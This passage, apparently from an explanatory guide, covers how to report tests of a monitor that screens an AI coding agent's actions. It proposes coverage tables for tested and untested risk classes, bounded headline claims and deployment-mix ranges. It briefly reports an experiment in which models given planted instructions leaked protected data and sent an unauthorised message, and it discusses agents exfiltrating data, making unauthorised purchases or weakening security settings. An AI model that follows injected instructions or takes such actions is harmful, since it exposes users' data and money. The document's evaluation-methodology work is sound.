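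A reporting standard can be detailed and still not cover what a test left out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its summary checklist includes the number of test items, the uncertainty of the results, and the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It also includes the threat the test is relevant to, but has no item for relevant threats that the test omits. A developer could therefore satisfy the whole checklist with a thorough account of one threat. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard is for assessing the reporting, not the quality of the test.

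Yu and colleagues found that 81% of safety benchmarks test only known risks. Their checklist for benchmark designers includes documenting excluded risks, which they rate as low effort, and acknowledging that a pass doesn't guarantee safety against untested risks. They used it to grade AIR-BENCH 2024, the benchmark built from 314 risks in regulations and company policies. It got full credit for comparing its coverage with that of older benchmarks, but only partial credit for documenting its own exclusions and for warning about untested risks.

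### Four entries for the coverage table

The coverage table should have a row for every class in the stated scope, and each row should carry one of four entries.

| Entry | When it applies | What to print |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | No scenario for the class ran properly | No recall, and the reason for the gap |
| Attempted, never elicited | Scenarios ran properly, but the agent never took the dangerous action | No recall, and the number of scenarios |
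| Tested with few cases | The monitor judged some cases, but too few for the precision needed | Cases caught, total cases and an interval |
| Tested adequately | The monitor judged enough cases for that precision | Recall, total cases and an interval |

A class with no cases should never get a recall of 0% or 100%, because readers would take either figure for a measurement.

"Not tested" and "attempted, never elicited" both mean that the monitor had nothing to judge, but the second also tells the company something about its agent. Suppose the company runs 100 purchase scenarios and the agent never attempts an unauthorised purchase. If the scenarios are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3% on the agent's rate of such attempts in scenarios like these. This bound applies only to the current agent and is not evidence about the monitor.

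Scenarios that break down don't count as attempts. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) re-examined their own experiment on four AI models that used simple tools, some of which came with planted instructions to forward data. The 10,200 runs were repeats of 180 distinct requests. Of these requests, 84 didn't meet the technical requirements for a usable result, including all 45 given to one model. Counting broken runs as resistance would have given that model a perfect score. Ahmed and Abbas put the 84 in a separate category and describe them as "not evidence of agent resistance".

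Ahmed and Abbas also report what they planned but did not carry out. Attack texts from other benchmarks never reached the models, and the labels for different defences had no effect on the prompts, so they make no claims about kinds of attack or about defences. They report three leaks of protected data and one unauthorised message, all from the same model, as events that happened in 180 requests, and decline to estimate a general attack rate.

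One of their result categories covers attacks that achieve a forbidden aim without leaking protected data. Its count is zero, and they keep it in the table. Two reviewers who had not seen the original labels would have put the unauthorised message in this category, making the count one. Because a zero can depend on a single labelling decision, a report should publish the labelling rule and any disagreement next to the count.

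In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give advice on filling empty rows. Their advice concerns scanners, automated tools that search records of AI activity for a particular behaviour and often grade it on a scale. They recommend checking a scanner on a sample with cases from every grade. If some grades are rare or missing, the evaluator may have to collect more data or create synthetic cases. The company could do the same for purchases.

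Dubois and colleagues also suggest removing incomplete runs while preparing the data. That is sensible for the analysis, but the company should record how many runs it removed from each class. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a class has no results because all its scenarios broke or because nobody tried to test it.

How many cases are enough depends on the precision the company needs, which it should decide before testing. Suppose it wants a 95% confidence interval for recall that is no more than 20 points wide. For credential misuse, catching 35 of 50 cases gives an interval from about 56% to 81%, which is too wide. About 80 cases would be enough if recall stayed near 70%.

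### Headlines and overall figures

Many people will read only the headline, so it should name the tested classes and describe what happened in the test. Yu and colleagues recommend "observed rate" over "probability", because a probability sounds like a forecast. The company can say that its monitor blocked 95% of the exfiltration attempts in its test. To say that the monitor has a 95% chance of blocking the next attempt, the company would need evidence that real attempts resemble the staged ones.

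An overall figure needs the deployment mix it assumes. Yu and colleagues show how much the mix can matter by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real chats. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content:

$$\text{self-harm: } 2.2\% \times 0.05\% \approx 0.001\% \qquad \text{sexual content: } 15.2\% \times 5.93\% \approx 0.9\%$$

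The two refusal rates are 13 points apart, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. (The paper prints 0.12% for sexual content, which doesn't match its inputs.) A category that nobody tested has no refusal rate to put into the formula, so an honest overall figure has to be a range.

Yu and colleagues also suggest a safety margin to allow for gaps in coverage, as engineers do when they build a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. It is hard to choose the size of the margin. The company's monitor missed 7.5% of the test actions, but with the company's own deployment mix it could miss as many as 30.5%, about four times the test figure. Even doubling the test figure to 15% would not cover that. A company that knows its mix should report the range of possible miss rates instead of using a margin. One that doesn't know its mix can still use a margin, but should say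 who chose it and why.

Better statistics on the tested cases don't support claims about untested risk classes either. AI 800-3, a statistical report from NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is more useful for most purposes, but if the benchmark contains only exfiltration attempts, neither figure covers unauthorised purchases, which are a different class of risk.

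To give a single number for all five classes, the company has to use the transfer assumption, and it should state that assumption in the same sentence as the number: "If the monitor does as well on the two untested classes as on the other three, its overall recall is about 87%." The company should also give the evidence for and against the assumption alongside the number, including that it failed to predict the monitor's low recall on credential misuse from the other two tested classes.

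### The company's claim, rewritten

Suppose the company's engineers staged all 1,000 actions and the test environment had no payment tool. The coverage table would look like this, with intervals that assume independent cases.

| Risk class | Cases | Source, or reason for the gap | Recall (95% interval) | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 700 | Staged by engineers | 95% (93–96%) | Tested adequately |
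| Destructive actions | 250 | Staged by engineers | 90% (86–93%) | Tested adequately |
| Credential misuse | 50 | Staged by engineers | 70% (56–81%) | Tested with few cases |
| Weakening of security settings | 0 | No scenarios written | No value | Not tested |
| Unauthorised purchases | 0 | No payment tool in the test | No value | Not tested |

If some actions can bypass the monitor, as some file edits do in Claude Code's auto mode, the table also needs a column for the route an action takes.

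The published claim could then read:

> In our tests, the monitor blocked 95% of 700 data exfiltration attempts, 90% of 250 destructive actions and 70% of 50 cases of credential misuse. We have not tested it on actions that weaken security settings or make unauthorised purchases, which our safety policy also covers. If dangerous actions in real use follow the mix we have estimated, the monitor blocks between 69.5% and 89.5% of them, before allowing for sampling error.

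The estimated mix should appear directly below, so that a customer whose agent makes many purchases can redo the calculation. The first two sentences are enough for a short headline.

The mix and the three measured recalls rule out a good part of the scale for the monitor's overall recall, even though the company didn't test every class. It would therefore be too timid, and wrong, for the company to write that its results give no information about overall recall. That claim would also conceal the useful bad news that even the top of the range is below the published 92.5%.

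A bolder company might write, "Adjusted for real-world use, our monitor catches 87% of dangerous actions." The adjustment corrects only the proportions of the three tested classes. For the two untested classes, the company has assumed the average catch rate of the tested ones without saying so. Readers may still trust this figure more than 92.5%, because it is lower and the word "adjusted" suggests care.

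### Untested classes in use

Anyone who deploys the monitor should treat an untested class as unprotected until a new test or another safeguard covers it. This rule is for deciding what the agent may do and does not imply that recall for that class is zero.

The customer could withhold the credit card, or have the bank limit it to small purchases from approved shops. An administrator could deny the agent permission to change security settings. These measures work even if the monitor catches nothing. Asking the user to confirm each payment is weaker, because people stop attending closely to such requests, as Anthropic found with Claude Code.

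Other safeguards need evidence too. If the company says a spending limit covers purchases, the coverage table should name the limit and record whether anyone has tried to get around it. The monitor's entry should stay "not tested", because another customer's setup may not have the limit.

A new test changes the entry only for the risk class it covers. If the monitor did well on enough purchase cases, the customer might relax the spending limit but would still not let the agent change security settings.

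### Objections to bounded claims

The coverage table needs a row only for each class in the scope the company claimed, which makes five rows, so the caveats are limited even though every list of risks is incomplete. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook on AI safety, warns that tests may miss entire categories of risk because nobody has thought of them. No table can list those, but one sentence can say that other dangers may exist. Deciding how finely to divide the classes is harder. "Unauthorised purchases" could become two rows, one for purchases that nobody requested and one for payments sent to the wrong place, and each of those could be split again. The company can reasonably stop splitting a class when it has no reason to expect different recall on the two halves. That takes judgement, and two careful evaluators may well draw the table differently.

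Readers also ignore caveats. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that people increasingly use evaluation results for certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to take account of readers without technical training. More disclaimers probably won't help these readers, since Yu and colleagues found acknowledgments of uncertainty, usually disclaimers, in 94% of the benchmarks they reviewed. General caveats are especially easy to skip because they apply to almost any evaluation. For example, when the US and UK AI safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because time and resources were limited. A specific caveat such as "We have not tested purchases" is more useful, because a customer with a company credit card can act on it.

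A report should also state the limit next to the score. NIST (2026) plans to show each score in its AITE evaluation programme with the dataset, task, metric and uncertainty. The company can go further by leaving the pooled 92.5% out of its announcement. A journalist could still quote only the 95% for exfiltration, but the quote would mislead readers only if it left out the name of the class.

A more serious worry is that published gaps help attackers. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in the NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, accept that evaluation results which help users judge a model can also help malicious actors. An attacker who reads "purchases: not tested" learns where to try first, but not whether the attack will work, because the monitor may be good at stopping purchases. If attempts take little effort, he could find out without the report. But customers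 can't protect themselves against a gap they don't know about.

Secrecy is easier to defend when one successful attack could kill many people. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, instead of publishing them, and including that party's statement in the report. For a classifier, the public table could list a broad class such as "biological weapons", while the institute sees which parts of it have no cases. The institute should still state whether any part of the class is untested, because otherwise the table will appear to cover the whole class. For the coding agent's purchases, by contrast, the company could close the testing gap within days and publish afterwards.

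Strict wording can put the developers who disclose most at a disadvantage. A rival that reports "92.5% of dangerous actions" without a table will look better than a company that admits to two gaps. Published grades can have the same effect. On the full checklist by Yu and colleagues, AIR-BENCH 2024 meets 7 of 37 items completely and 15 in part. A reader who sees only that grade may prefer an ungraded benchmark that documents less.

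Buyers can reverse this incentive by treating every class as untested when a report has no coverage table. The rival that published no table then counts as having no tested classes, while the company counts as having three. The company also gains from further testing, since each newly tested class narrows its range. But this works only if buyers or regulators apply the same rule to everyone, and common rules for classifiers are still some way off. Amironesei and Dunietz leave guardrail classifiers out of their draft because they found too little established practice on documenting whole AI systems. Until such rules exist, a company that publishes its gaps may lose some sales to one that doesn't.
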